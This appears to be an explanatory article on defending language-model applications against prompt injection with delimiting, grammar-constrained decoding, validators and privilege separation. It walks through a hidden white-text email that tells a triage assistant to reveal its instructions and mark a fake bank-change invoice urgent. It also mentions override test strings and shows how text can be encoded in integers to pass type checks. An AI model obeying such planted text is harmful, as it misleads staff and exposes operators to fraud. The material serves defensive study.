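# Output validation and grammar-constrained parsing as a defence against prompt injection

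## Prompt injection and the three places where format rules apply

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. The attacker places text in the model's input that makes the model depart from the task its operator or user set. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV asking for approval, or a web page might contain a command addressed to any assistant that summarises it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) dates the name to 2022. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) puts prompt injection first on its list of vulnerabilities in language-model applications.

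Some defences against prompt injection try to recognise hostile text or train the model to ignore it, while others impose rules on format. An application can mark where untrusted input begins and ends, which is called delimiting. Untrusted input is any content an attacker may have written, such as an email, a web page or the result of a tool. The application can also restrict the model's output to a grammar, a finite set of rules that defines which strings are valid. Before anything acts on the finished output, the application can run a validator, ordinary code that accepts or rejects the output by fixed rules. Grammars and validators are attractive mainly because they apply the same rules whatever the model has read, but an output can satisfy every rule and still be the one the attacker wanted.

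### One sequence of tokens

A developer typically writes a prompt template, which contains fixed instructions and a gap that the application fills at run time with an email or a retrieved document. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), a study of one template engine, calls the boundary between instruction and data "purely textual". A tokenizer splits the combined text into tokens (words and word fragments), and the model computes a probability for each possible next token from all the tokens before it.

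Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, express this in symbols, where *s* is the operator's instruction, *x* the data and *f* the model. Without an attack, the application returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), where ⊕ joins two strings end to end. The attacker replaces *x* with a compromised version *x̃*, in the simplest case *x* with a new instruction appended, and the application returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*). The attacker doesn't need to change *s* or have access to the model. Controlling part of the string is enough, because *f* receives only the joined string. Their definition covers an application that performs the attacker's task instead of the intended one. A wider definition suits systems that take actions, since these can complete the user's task and also carry out the attacker's.

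Chat models use markers in the input to label each stretch of text as the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, the model's own earlier output or the result of a tool, and developers train the models to give these roles different weight. However, the markers travel in the same sequence as the text they label, so a malicious tool result can imitate them, as Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. The tokenizer on the server determines whether the model receives the imitation as the single reserved token of a genuine marker or as a run of ordinary tokens. Even if the tokenizer always keeps the two apart, training only makes the model more likely to respect the boundaries between roles, and no component of the model enforces them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that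 models infer the source of a text largely from its style, so a model can treat a command inside a tool result as the user's if it sounds like a user's request.

In a direct injection the attacker types hostile text into the application, while in an indirect injection the attacker puts it in content that the application later fetches for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and listed several ways to deliver it: a web page that a search will retrieve, an email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or a snippet that users copy and paste. Delimiting fits the indirect case better because the application usually knows which part of the input came from outside, whereas in a direct attack the hostile text and the request arrive as one message.

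The damage a prompt injection can do depends on how the model's output is used. A model that only answers can mislead its reader. An agent is a model that also calls tools in a loop. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model generates the name and parameters of a tool call, software executes the call, and the result is added to the context the model uses to generate the next call. A single poisoned result can therefore influence every later action. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, described the problem as still unsolved and more dangerous now that agents can act, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

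A tool call is a formatted output. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model emits an agreed string, such as the name of a search function with search terms in brackets, and ordinary code scans the output for it. Filtering such strings out of incoming emails is easy but does little good, because the attacker can write instructions in plain English, which the model then turns into a correctly formatted call.

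### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on programs that query databases using the language SQL. A vulnerable program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a string, for example to look up the customer whose name matches what the visitor typed. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a condition that is always true, the quotation mark ends the name early and the query returns every customer's record.

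The standard remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder where the name belongs. The database parses the query into a fixed parse tree, which determines which parts are commands and which are values. Only the placeholder's leaf is then filled with the visitor's text, which cannot add a branch to the tree, whatever it contains.

A language model has no parse tree to hold fixed. David C writes that inside it there is "only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He compares the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party manipulates into misusing its privileges. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". On this view, operators can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and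 should rely more on deterministic safeguards outside the model than on keeping hostile text away from it. This is a judgement about current models, not a proof that no model can separate instructions from data. Researchers have tried to build that separation into the model itself, for example by representing instructions and data differently at its input layer.

A grammar on the output provides part of what a parameterised query does, since it fixes the structure before the data arrives. The two differ in who should determine the values. A visitor looking up a customer is entitled to choose the name that fills the placeholder. When an assistant fills in a "priority" field for an email, the value should be the operator's assessment, but the email's author can influence it.

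### One email at three checkpoints

A small company might use a language model to triage its email. For each incoming message, the model must return four fields: *category* (billing, support, sales, legal or other), *urgent* (true or false), *priority* (an integer from 0 to 100) and *summary* (up to 200 characters). A schema names these fields and gives the type and range of each. Developers usually write it in a notation called JSON Schema. Ordinary software then files the message by category, sorts the queue by priority and shows the summary to staff.

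Someone posing as a supplier sends a message. The visible text is a routine invoice, due in thirty days. Below it, in white text on a white background, the sender makes two requests to the assistant. The first is to abandon the triage and write out its own instructions in full. The second is to treat the message as urgent, give it a priority of 98 and summarise it as "Supplier has changed bank details. Finance has approved payment today."

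*Before the model runs*, the application delimits the message. It may enclose the text in tags or a random string, or transform it so that it looks unlike an instruction, and it uses the prompt to instruct the model to treat the marked text as data. These steps only add or change tokens in the model's input. Any hidden requests are still there, so delimiting helps only to the extent that it makes the model less likely to follow them.

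*During generation*, constrained decoding enforces the grammar by giving zero probability, at each step, to any token that would break it. The model can no longer answer the request for the full instructions with a free-standing essay, because the grammar doesn't allow one. It could still leak a fragment of the instructions through *summary*, which is a free-text field. The grammar doesn't block the request for a priority of 98.

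*After generation*, the validator checks the finished output and can apply rules that are difficult or impossible to express in a grammar, such as that the summary contains no web address or that "urgent" requires a sender already on file. When a rule fails, the application can discard the output, try again or hand the message to a person. Each added rule also risks rejecting a legitimate output. If the company wrote only the rule against web addresses, the output passes because it has four fields of the right type and no link, and the false invoice goes to the top of the billing queue.

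### Well formed, permitted, correct

Three easily confused properties of an output matter in the triage case. An output is *well formed* if it satisfies the grammar. It is *permitted* if the operator's policy allows its values and the actions that follow from them. It is *correct* if performing the task faithfully on that input would have produced it. Four possible outputs for the supplier's message show how an output can have some of these properties without the others, assuming that policy forbids links in summaries and has no rule about senders.

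| Output for the supplier's message | Well formed | Permitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page of prose reciting the assistant's instructions | no | no | no |
| Four valid fields, with a link to an outside site in the summary | yes | no | no |
| Billing, urgent, priority 98, "Finance has approved payment today" | yes | yes | no |
| Billing, not urgent, priority 30, "Invoice, due in thirty days" | yes | yes | yes |

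The output with priority 98 is a valid harmful output because it passes every format check and does what the attacker wants. Liu and colleagues identified the same gap in a simpler setting. A spam filter built on a language model can treat any response other than "spam" or "non-spam" as a sign of attack, but a spammer wants the response "non-spam", which is valid. The check fails whenever the attacker's task is of the same type as the intended one.

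Code can use fixed rules to check whether an output is well formed and whether it complies with the operator's written policy. Correctness is harder to check. To determine whether this email deserved a priority of 98, software would have to assess the email itself, which is the job the company gave to the model. Software can check correctness in some cases where an independent record exists. For example, it can compare bank details in a message with those on file, which is more useful here than any limit on the length of the summary. An incorrect output does not prove an attack, since models also misjudge legitimate emails.

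### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Suppose the company now wants the assistant to act on its mail, by replying or scheduling payments. A single model that reads the email and has the tools would expose those tools to every sender. In April 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between a *quarantined model*, which reads untrusted input and has no tools, and a *privileged model*, which chooses actions and never sees the raw untrusted text. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

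In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model outputs a command to fetch the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it in a variable. The privileged model then outputs a command to summarise that variable. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary in a second variable and reports only that the work is complete. When the privileged model outputs a command to display the second variable, the controller shows the user the summary. The privileged model refers to the email and the summary by variable name and never receives the text of either.

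Willison allows one exception, which is that if the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the output is one of them and pass it on directly. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to values such as numbers and Booleans (true or false). This structured data is the handoff, and in the triage assistant it can include *category*, *urgent* and *priority*. The summary's 200 characters are enough room for a new instruction, so the controller should pass on only a variable name that stands for it.

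A prompt injection can still produce a false answer that the format permits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a model that reads files one at a time and reports whether each is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to mark it as an invoice but can do nothing else, and an attacker could get the same result by submitting a real invoice. The remaining risk depends on how the answer is used. A stray file in an accounts folder is a nuisance, but if a false "approved" releases a payment, that answer alone is enough for the attack to succeed.

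The variable names do not solve everything either. If the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from a hostile email, the privileged model may send a document there without seeing the address. Willison acknowledged a flaw in the pattern in April 2025, after Google DeepMind had published CaMeL. That system turns the user's request into a small program and checks at each step where the data may go. Willison had already conceded in his original post that the design is laborious to build, that one careless feature can leak untrusted text to the privileged model, and that text on the screen can still deceive the person reading it.

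### Measuring a defence

Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but studies define success differently. InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents, counts a success when the agent calls the attacker's tool after reading a poisoned result. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs whole tasks in simulated workspaces, bank accounts and travel agencies, then checks the state of the environment to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved, so the two benchmarks' percentages are not comparable. For a classifier, an apparent success can be ambiguous because "non-spam" might have been the correct answer. Liu and colleagues therefore paired messages whose true labels differed from the label the attacker wanted.

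The companion measure to attack success rate is *utility*, the share of legitimate tasks the system completes. Debenedetti and colleagues report it both without an attack and under attack, where a task counts only if the agent solves it with no malicious side effect. A low attack success rate alone can make a useless system look good. Dongol (2026) observes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a monitor which denies every tool call is trivially secure by his formal criterion. A validator that rejects every triage result would likewise have an attack success rate of zero.

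The strength of the attacker matters as much as the choice of measure. Many evaluations replay a fixed list of known injections. An *adaptive attack* is instead designed with knowledge of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. They argue that a defence is not robust if any one adaptive attack defeats it. Withstanding several such attacks does not prove that a defence is robust, since a better search may still succeed.

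Format defences are especially easy to overestimate when they are tested with standard attacks. A standard test string tells the model to ignore its instructions and print a fixed word. The triage assistant's grammar would block that word as a free-standing reply every time, so the testers would report no successful attacks. But an attacker who has seen the schema would ask for a priority of 98, which the grammar allows.

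## How a grammar restricts a model's output and what a validator checks

A priority of 98 passes the triage assistant's grammar because constrained decoding checks each token against the rules and the output so far, not against the email. Many developers don't use a grammar. They describe the format in the prompt and rely on a validator to catch replies that break it.

### One step of constrained decoding

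At each step of ordinary generation, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampler draws the next token. Constrained decoding adds a filter between the scores and the sampler:

1. The software takes the prefix *u*, which is the output so far.
2. It finds the admissible set *A*(*u*), which contains every token *v* such that *u* followed by *v* is still the beginning of some valid string. The token that ends the reply is admissible only when *u* is already a complete valid string.
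3. It sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity, which makes that token's probability zero. This is the mask.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. The sampler draws a token, the software appends it to the prefix, and the cycle repeats until the sampler draws the end token.

Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, put the mask and the renormalisation into one formula. Let *p*(*v* | *u*) be the model's own probability for token *v* after the prefix *u*, and *q*(*v* | *u*) the probability after masking. Then

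*q*(*v* | *u*) = *p*(*v* | *u*) / Σ *p*(*w* | *u*) if *v* is in *A*(*u*), and *q*(*v* | *u*) = 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over all tokens *w* in *A*(*u*).

A hostile email can shift *p*, because the model computes it from everything in its context, but cannot add a token to *A*(*u*), which the software computes from the grammar and the prefix alone. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) similarly distinguishes masking, which makes some outputs impossible, from prompting and fine-tuning, which only change how probable an output is. The grammar must come from a trusted party, because a hostile grammar can push a model into producing harmful text, a risk that *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) examines.

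In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove that any reply that finishes with the end token is valid. The sampler can draw only tokens that keep the output a prefix of some valid string, and it can draw the end token only when the output is itself a valid string. They also prove that two grammars defining the same set of strings produce the same mask at every step, although one may need far more computation. A developer assessing what an attacker can still obtain therefore needs to examine the set of valid strings and can ignore how the rules are phrased.

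### The priority field, token by token

Suppose the model has read the false supplier's email and generated its reply through the colon after "priority". The grammar now requires an integer from 0 to 100 in plain digits, followed by a comma. The probabilities below are invented, and only four tokens have a nonzero probability, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Candidate token | Model's probability | Admissible | Probability after masking |
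|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.50 | yes | 0.77 |
| high | 0.25 | no | 0 |
| 30 | 0.15 | yes | 0.23 |
| 980 | 0.10 | no | 0 |

The mask removes "high" because it isn't a number, and "980" because no integer from 0 to 100 begins with those digits. The two remaining tokens had a combined probability of 0.65, so the software divides each one's probability by 0.65, which raises the probability of 98 from 0.50 to 0.77. The mask makes the attacker's value more likely here because that value gains part of the malformed replies' probability.

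If the sampler draws 98, only the comma can follow, since a third digit would take the number above 100. The comma therefore has probability 1, whatever the model's scores were. The name of the next field and its opening quotation mark are also fixed. Inside the summary, the grammar allows almost any token until the text reaches 200 characters, so the model's own probabilities determine nearly everything. *Decode-Time Grammars* measures this freedom in bits, with zero for fixed text and close to the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size per token for unconstrained text.

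### Finite automata and stacks

A simple engine would test every token in the vocabulary at every step. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, showed how to do most of this work in advance for regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. Software can compile a regular expression into a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads characters. The automaton accepts a string if it is in a state marked as accepting after reading the last character.

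Five states are enough for the priority field: no digits yet, a lone "1", a lone digit from 2 to 9, the digits "10", and a number that can take no more digits. The automaton needs a separate state for "10" because one more zero gives 100, which is allowed. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead if none does. The third digit of the token "980" takes the priority automaton into a dead state, so the engine masks the whole token.

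Willard and Louf precompute an index that lists the tokens the automaton can read from each state. In their example, the pattern describes decimal numbers and the vocabulary has five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the index excludes "A". After ".2", it leaves only "42" and "1", because a number can't have a second decimal point. During generation, the engine looks up the current state in the index, and the average lookup time doesn't grow with the size of the vocabulary.

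The triage reply is flat, with four fields in a fixed order, so a finite automaton can describe all of it. JSON in general lets objects and lists nest to any depth, and each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't track an unlimited number of open brackets. A pushdown automaton can, because it also has a stack, where it adds an entry when it enters an inner structure and removes the entry when that structure closes. The rules it follows form a context-free grammar, in which a rule may refer to another rule or to itself.

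The stack makes precomputation harder because it can grow without limit, so no index can cover every possible stack. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this problem by checking in advance the great majority of tokens, those whose validity can be decided from the top of the stack alone. The exceptions are tokens that run past the end of the current structure, such as one consisting of two closing brackets, whose validity depends on what lies further down the stack. With the Llama 3.1 model and a JSON grammar, only 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens needed the full stack. Agents add a complication because the required format changes between tool calls, even within one reply. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, built an engine that switches grammar when the model emits a given tag, and report almost no added delay.

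### Asking for JSON and checking afterwards

The alternative is to state the schema in the prompt, parse the reply, and retry with the error message if that fails. The schema is then only text in the model's context, alongside the hostile email, and is enforced only after the model replies.

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) measured how often models break a schema under this arrangement. In August 2026 he sent nine OpenAI and Anthropic models questions from two public datasets, one on general knowledge and one on company finances. Each question went through three stages (identify the entities, gather facts, answer), and each stage had a schema with length caps, numeric ranges and a required pattern for identifiers. Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, validated every reply. After a failure, the software retried up to three times with the error message added to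 the prompt. The table shows the share of attempts that failed under the main version of the schemas.

| Model | Attempts | Failed | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 66.1% | formatting marks around the JSON |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 21.4% | formatting marks around the JSON |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 16.0% | returned the schema itself |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 15.7% | text too long |
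| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 13.6% | identifier broke the pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 5.3% | identifier broke the pattern |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 4.9% | text too long |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 4.1% | identifier broke the pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 3.5% | identifier broke the pattern |

Across all 3,997 attempts, including some with altered schemas, 28.2% failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures, and without it the failure rate was 9.3%. Stripping the formatting marks that make text display as a block of code fixed just under half of the affected replies, and most of the rest were also too long. With retries, 948 of 973 runs completed all three stages.

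Verma's questions contained no attacks, so these rates are a baseline for ordinary error. At such rates a malformed reply is weak evidence of prompt injection, and an application that raised an alarm at each one would mostly flag ordinary errors. Tight length caps also added to the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 of 178 attempts, but only 10 when Verma checked the same stored replies against looser caps.

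Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, describes a similar loop. The agent submits its final answer through a special tool, and the toolkit validates it against the developer's schema. If the answer doesn't match, the tool returns an error and the agent tries again. If no attempt succeeds within the retry limit, the application receives an error instead of data. More dangerously, versions before 2.1.205 silently ignored a schema that was not valid JSON Schema and returned unstructured text, so a developer's typo could switch off the check.

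### The arithmetic of retries

A retry gives a malicious reply another chance as well as an honest one. Suppose that on each try the model produces a malicious reply that passes the validator with probability *p*, and that every other reply fails. The probability that a malicious reply gets through within *k* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a validator misses a malicious reply with probability *p* = 0.1 on each try, the probability that at least one gets through in five independent tries is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

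The attacker's chance is lower if honest replies can also pass, because the loop stops at the first reply that passes. If an honest reply passes on half of the tries, the attacker's chance over five tries is about 0.16, still more than the 0.1 for a single try. However, an attacker who can send five emails can start the loop five times, whatever the retry limit.

In practice, repeated attempts are rarely independent. In Verma's study, none of Claude Haiku 4.5's 475 first attempts passed, but 240 of the second attempts did, after the model received the error message. The same feedback could help an attack by showing a model that is already following a hostile instruction which rule to satisfy next. It can also reveal a rule missing from the prompt, as happened with one rule in Verma's validator. An application can limit the risk by retrying only after formatting errors, such as a missing bracket,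 and sending any reply that breaks a security rule, such as one with a link in the summary, straight to a person.

### The layers of a validator

A thorough validator checks output in several layers. The table applies these layers to the triage assistant, using an invented rule for the third, and shows how much of each a grammar can enforce.

| Layer | Example | Can a grammar replace it? |
|---|---|---|
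| Syntax | The reply is one complete JSON object | Yes, if generation ends normally |
| Types and ranges | *priority* is an integer from 0 to 100 | Yes, if the engine supports the rule |
| Rules across fields | An urgent message has a priority of at least 50 | Only for simple rules |
| Trusted records | Bank details match those on file | Only as a list of permitted values |
| Escaping | The staff web page shows the summary as plain text | No |

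A grammar is well suited to enforcing syntax, types and ranges. Constrained decoding prevents errors in these, so the application needs no retries for them. Some validators go beyond the schema and also check the reply for a random code or an authentication tag.

*Rules across fields* are harder for a grammar to enforce. Because *urgent* comes before *priority* in the triage reply, a grammar could have one branch for urgent messages, with priorities from 50 to 100, and another for the rest. JSON Schema has if-then-else keywords for such conditions. But the number of branches grows quickly as a rule involves more fields, and some rules need computation. For example, one of Verma's checks required a stated count of entities to equal the number in the list. He notes that custom Pydantic checks like this have no counterpart in JSON Schema and that a decoder can't enforce them.

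A grammar can include a list of values from trusted records. Tuccio and colleagues limited a model to 8,804 permitted values for one task, so a grammar could require a payee to be one of a company's suppliers. But it couldn't verify that the supplier had sent the invoice. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) found the same difference between permitted and correct output in code that calls web services. They translated each service's published specification into regular expressions, and constrained decoding cut illegal addresses, methods and arguments to zero. It also more than doubled the average share of correct calls in their synthetic tests, but they had to check correctness separately by comparing each call with a reference answer.

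*Escaping* changes how a value is written, whereas the other layers accept or reject it. JSON has its own escaping rules, but a parser undoes them and passes the original characters to the next program. A summary containing an HTML image tag is a valid JSON string, but if the staff web page inserts it without escaping, the browser treats it as markup and may fetch an image from the attacker's server. A value in a database query should instead be passed through a placeholder in a parameterised query. The dangerous characters depend on the receiving program, so developers should escape each value at the point of use.

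### Where the guarantee stops

Alpay and Senturk's proof covers only replies that finish with the end token. If the application's length limit cuts a reply off in the middle of the summary, the output is only the beginning of a valid string. A strict parser rejects it, but a lenient parser that adds the missing closing quotation marks and brackets would pass on an unfinished summary.

A provider may stop a reply on safety grounds. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to check for a stop reason of "refusal", and the Agent SDK's documentation warns them not to use any structured data that comes with a refusal. If a message triggers a refusal, the triage assistant gets no result, so the company has to decide in advance how to handle the message. Passing it to a person is safer than giving it a default priority.

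Engines support only parts of JSON Schema, and those parts differ between engines. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six engines on thousands of real schemas and on the official JSON Schema test suite. An engine is over-constrained if it blocks valid output, which makes it less useful, and under-constrained if it allows invalid output, which means the developer can't rely on its guarantee. XGrammar was under-constrained at least once in 38 of the test suite's 45 categories, and another engine, Guidance, in one. The commercial services from OpenAI and Google rejected many schemas, but their output nearly always matched the schemas they accepted. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the set of large schemas from GitHub, and its output matched all of those. These results date from January 2025 and may not describe current versions.

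Current products don't enforce every constraint a schema can express. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* states that constrained decoding makes replies match the schema, but only for a subset of JSON Schema. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists numerical and string-length constraints among the unsupported features. On that service, the triage schema would guarantee that *priority* is an integer, but a validator would have to check that it lies between 0 and 100 and that the summary stays within 200 characters. The Agent SDK accepts the keyword that declares a string to be an email address, but its validator doesn't check that the string is one.

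Masking can distort the model's probabilities because it checks whether a valid ending exists but ignores how likely the model is to reach it. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with strings of five binary digits. Their grammar accepts 00000 and every string that begins with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. If the model assigns all strings equal probability, each valid one should have probability 1/17. But the mask allows both digits at the first step, so the sampler draws 0 half of the time. The mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 comes out with probability 1/2.

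To avoid the distortion, an engine would have to weight each token by the probability that the model goes on to complete a valid string, but calculating that probability exactly takes too much computation. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate it. On average, their method brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking alone, by a standard measure of divergence. The effect of constrained decoding on output quality varies. Geng and colleagues found that it slightly improved accuracy on three reasoning tasks, for example from 80.1% to 83.8% on school mathematics problems with the best engine. Tuccio and colleagues warn of substantial losses when the grammar excludes what the model would otherwise have been likely to write.

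None of these three studies includes an attacker, so they don't show whether distortion makes injections more or less successful. The mechanism does suggest a risk for the triage assistant, because the grammar rules out the prose warning that a model might otherwise give if it recognised the supplier's message as suspicious. Unless the schema has a value such as "suspicious", the model can only warn in the summary, and it must still choose a category and a priority.

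*Order of generation.* The five-step procedure assumes that a model generates its output from left to right, but diffusion language models fill in several positions at once. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a point is acceptable in either position, but a model that fills the two positions independently may produce "..". The paper's method samples all the positions jointly, which restores the guarantee of valid output for any constraint that a finite automaton can express.

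## What can be proved about restricted outputs

Let *L* be the language of a grammar, meaning the set of strings it allows. Under Alpay and Senturk's guarantee, any reply *y* that finishes normally belongs to *L*. This holds whatever probabilities the model assigns, so it covers a model that is following an attacker's instructions. But the guarantee gives no reason to expect one member of *L* over another, and an attacker who controls the model completely can obtain any *y* in *L*.

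If the application also runs a validator, the attacker can obtain any *y* in *L* that passes it. Call that set *A*. Most injections give the attacker less than complete control, since a model may ignore a hostile request or follow only half of it, but a security proof can't rely on the model's resistance. It has to consider the worst case, which is

max harm(*y*) over all *y* in *A*,

where harm(*y*) depends on what the receiving software does with *y*. The grammar and the validator determine *A*, but they have no influence on the harm that each member of *A* can do.

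### Counting what a reply can convey

The capacity of a schema, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outputs it allows. When fields are independent, their capacities add because their numbers of possible values multiply. The count for the triage assistant is as follows.

| Field | Permitted values | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| *category* | 5 | 2.32 |
| *urgent* | 2 | 1.00 |
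| *priority* | 101 | 6.66 |
| These three together | 5 × 2 × 101 = 1,010 | 9.98 |
| *summary*, 200 characters | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,314 |

The last row assumes printable ASCII, which has 95 characters including the space, so each character adds log₂ 95, or about 6.57 bits. Allowing shorter summaries adds less than 0.02 bits to the total. The summary therefore accounts for more than 99% of the schema's capacity.

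These figures cover only the parsed values. The same JSON object can be written with different spacing, so a program that reads the raw reply may receive more bits than the table shows. A controller can remove these extra bits by parsing the reply and rewriting the values in one standard form.

Capacity limits how much a hijacked model can leak in one reply. Suppose the company's automatic reply shows senders the three small fields. A model with a secret key in its instructions could encode at most 9.98 bits of the key in each reply, so leaking a 128-bit key would take at least 13 messages. The schema doesn't limit how many messages an attacker can send, so the company would need a separate limit per sender.

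A validator rule can reduce capacity without affecting the attack. If urgent messages must have a priority of at least 50, the three small fields have 760 valid combinations instead of 1,010, and their capacity falls to 9.57 bits. The supplier's false "billing, urgent, priority 98" is still valid.

Capacity doesn't limit damage either. A Boolean field that approves a payment has a capacity of one bit, but the loss can be as large as the payment. A stored summary that nobody reads has more than a thousand times that capacity and may do no harm. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, make this distinction for their system, which controls what agents may do with data. Its schema check limits the shape and size of a returned value, but an attacker can still choose a false value that the schema allows.

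### Why the output alone cannot show that it is correct

Suppose the company's finance department sends a genuine message saying that a supplier has changed its bank details and that finance has approved payment today. A faithful triage might return "billing, urgent, priority 98" and a summary in the message's own words. The false supplier's email can produce exactly the same output through an injection. A validator that examines only the output receives the same string in both cases, so it cannot accept the honest result and reject the attacker's.

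The argument applies to any task. Let *C* be the set of outputs that are correct for at least one honest input. A validator that never rejects a correct reply can reject only outputs outside *C*, so an attacker who controls the model can obtain any output in *C*. If the company rejects some *y* in *C* to stop an attack, it also fails to answer every honest input for which *y* is the right answer.

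The same limit applies to a more sophisticated validator. If a trained classifier receives only *y*, it rejects the honest and malicious copies with the same probability *r*. More training data won't help, because the output is identical in both cases. Rejection can still be worthwhile when an output is rare among honest messages. If one honest message in a thousand gets a priority above 95, staff can review every message above that threshold with little effort, but they need information besides the output to tell which are genuine.

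The extra information can come from several places:

- *The input.* Code that has the original email can detect white text on a white background, or a sender who has never written before. A second model could compare the summary with the email, but it would have to read the same hostile text.
- *A trusted record.* The finance system either contains an approval for this payment or it doesn't.
- *The user's intent.* If an employee asked the assistant to pay £400 to a named supplier, code can compare the payee and the amount with that request. This works only if the software recorded the request before any untrusted text could change it.
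- *Provenance.* Software can record where each value came from and refuse to let a value derived from an unknown sender's email approve a payment, whatever the value is.

### Whether a number can carry a command

Systems that split the work between a quarantined and a privileged model often rely on the claim that small data types are safe to pass between them. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) builds a defence on this claim. It states that an integer, which it defines with no upper limit, can't represent a command because a command requires free text. It makes the same claim for floating-point numbers and Booleans.

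Without a limit, the claim is false as a statement about information. Computers already store text as numbers. The letters of "PAY" have the codes 80, 65 and 89, which combine into one integer:

80 × 256² + 65 × 256 + 89 = 5,259,609.

An integer of about 400 digits can encode any 200-character summary, and so can a long enough list of small values. Seven Booleans can encode one ASCII character, so 1,400 Booleans can encode the whole summary. Three labels from the triage assistant's five categories have 125 combinations, enough for the 95 printable ASCII characters, so a list of 600 labels can also encode it.

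Encoded text has no effect until something decodes it. Software that sorts a queue by priority only compares numbers, so it never decodes the text. A privileged language model might, since models can often recognise character codes, and only an experiment can show whether it would then obey the message. The claim therefore holds only if the size of each value and the length of each list are limited, and the reader uses each value only as a number or label. Kravchenko and colleagues enforce the size condition with schemas that accept Booleans, bounded integers, decimals of fixed precision, closed lists of options and bounded arrays, and reject free text, unbounded numbers and open-ended collections. Even then, many small values can together encode a longer message if one model requests them and keeps them all in its context.

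Enumerated values also require that a trusted party write the options. If the options are the subject lines in an inbox, an attacker can send an email with a command as its subject line. A trusted list prevents this, but the attacker may still be able to influence which option is selected. If the options are "reply", "forward" and "delete", the value "delete" contains no instruction, but it can still cause the privileged model to delete an email.

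### Labels and hidden variables in FIDES

Information-flow control is a method from the 1970s for tracking provenance in ordinary programs. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, combines the labels when it combines the data, and checks them before the data reaches a sensitive operation. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

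Each value in FIDES has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. A value that combines several sources is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document and Ben, Cat and Dan another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both. A model's reply gets the combined label of everything in the model's context, because the software can't determine precisely which parts influenced the reply.

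Before each tool call, ordinary code checks a policy. One rule allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if it is labelled trusted. Another allows sending a message only if every recipient may read its contents. A hostile email can still make the model request a payment, but the request is then labelled untrusted and the code refuses it.

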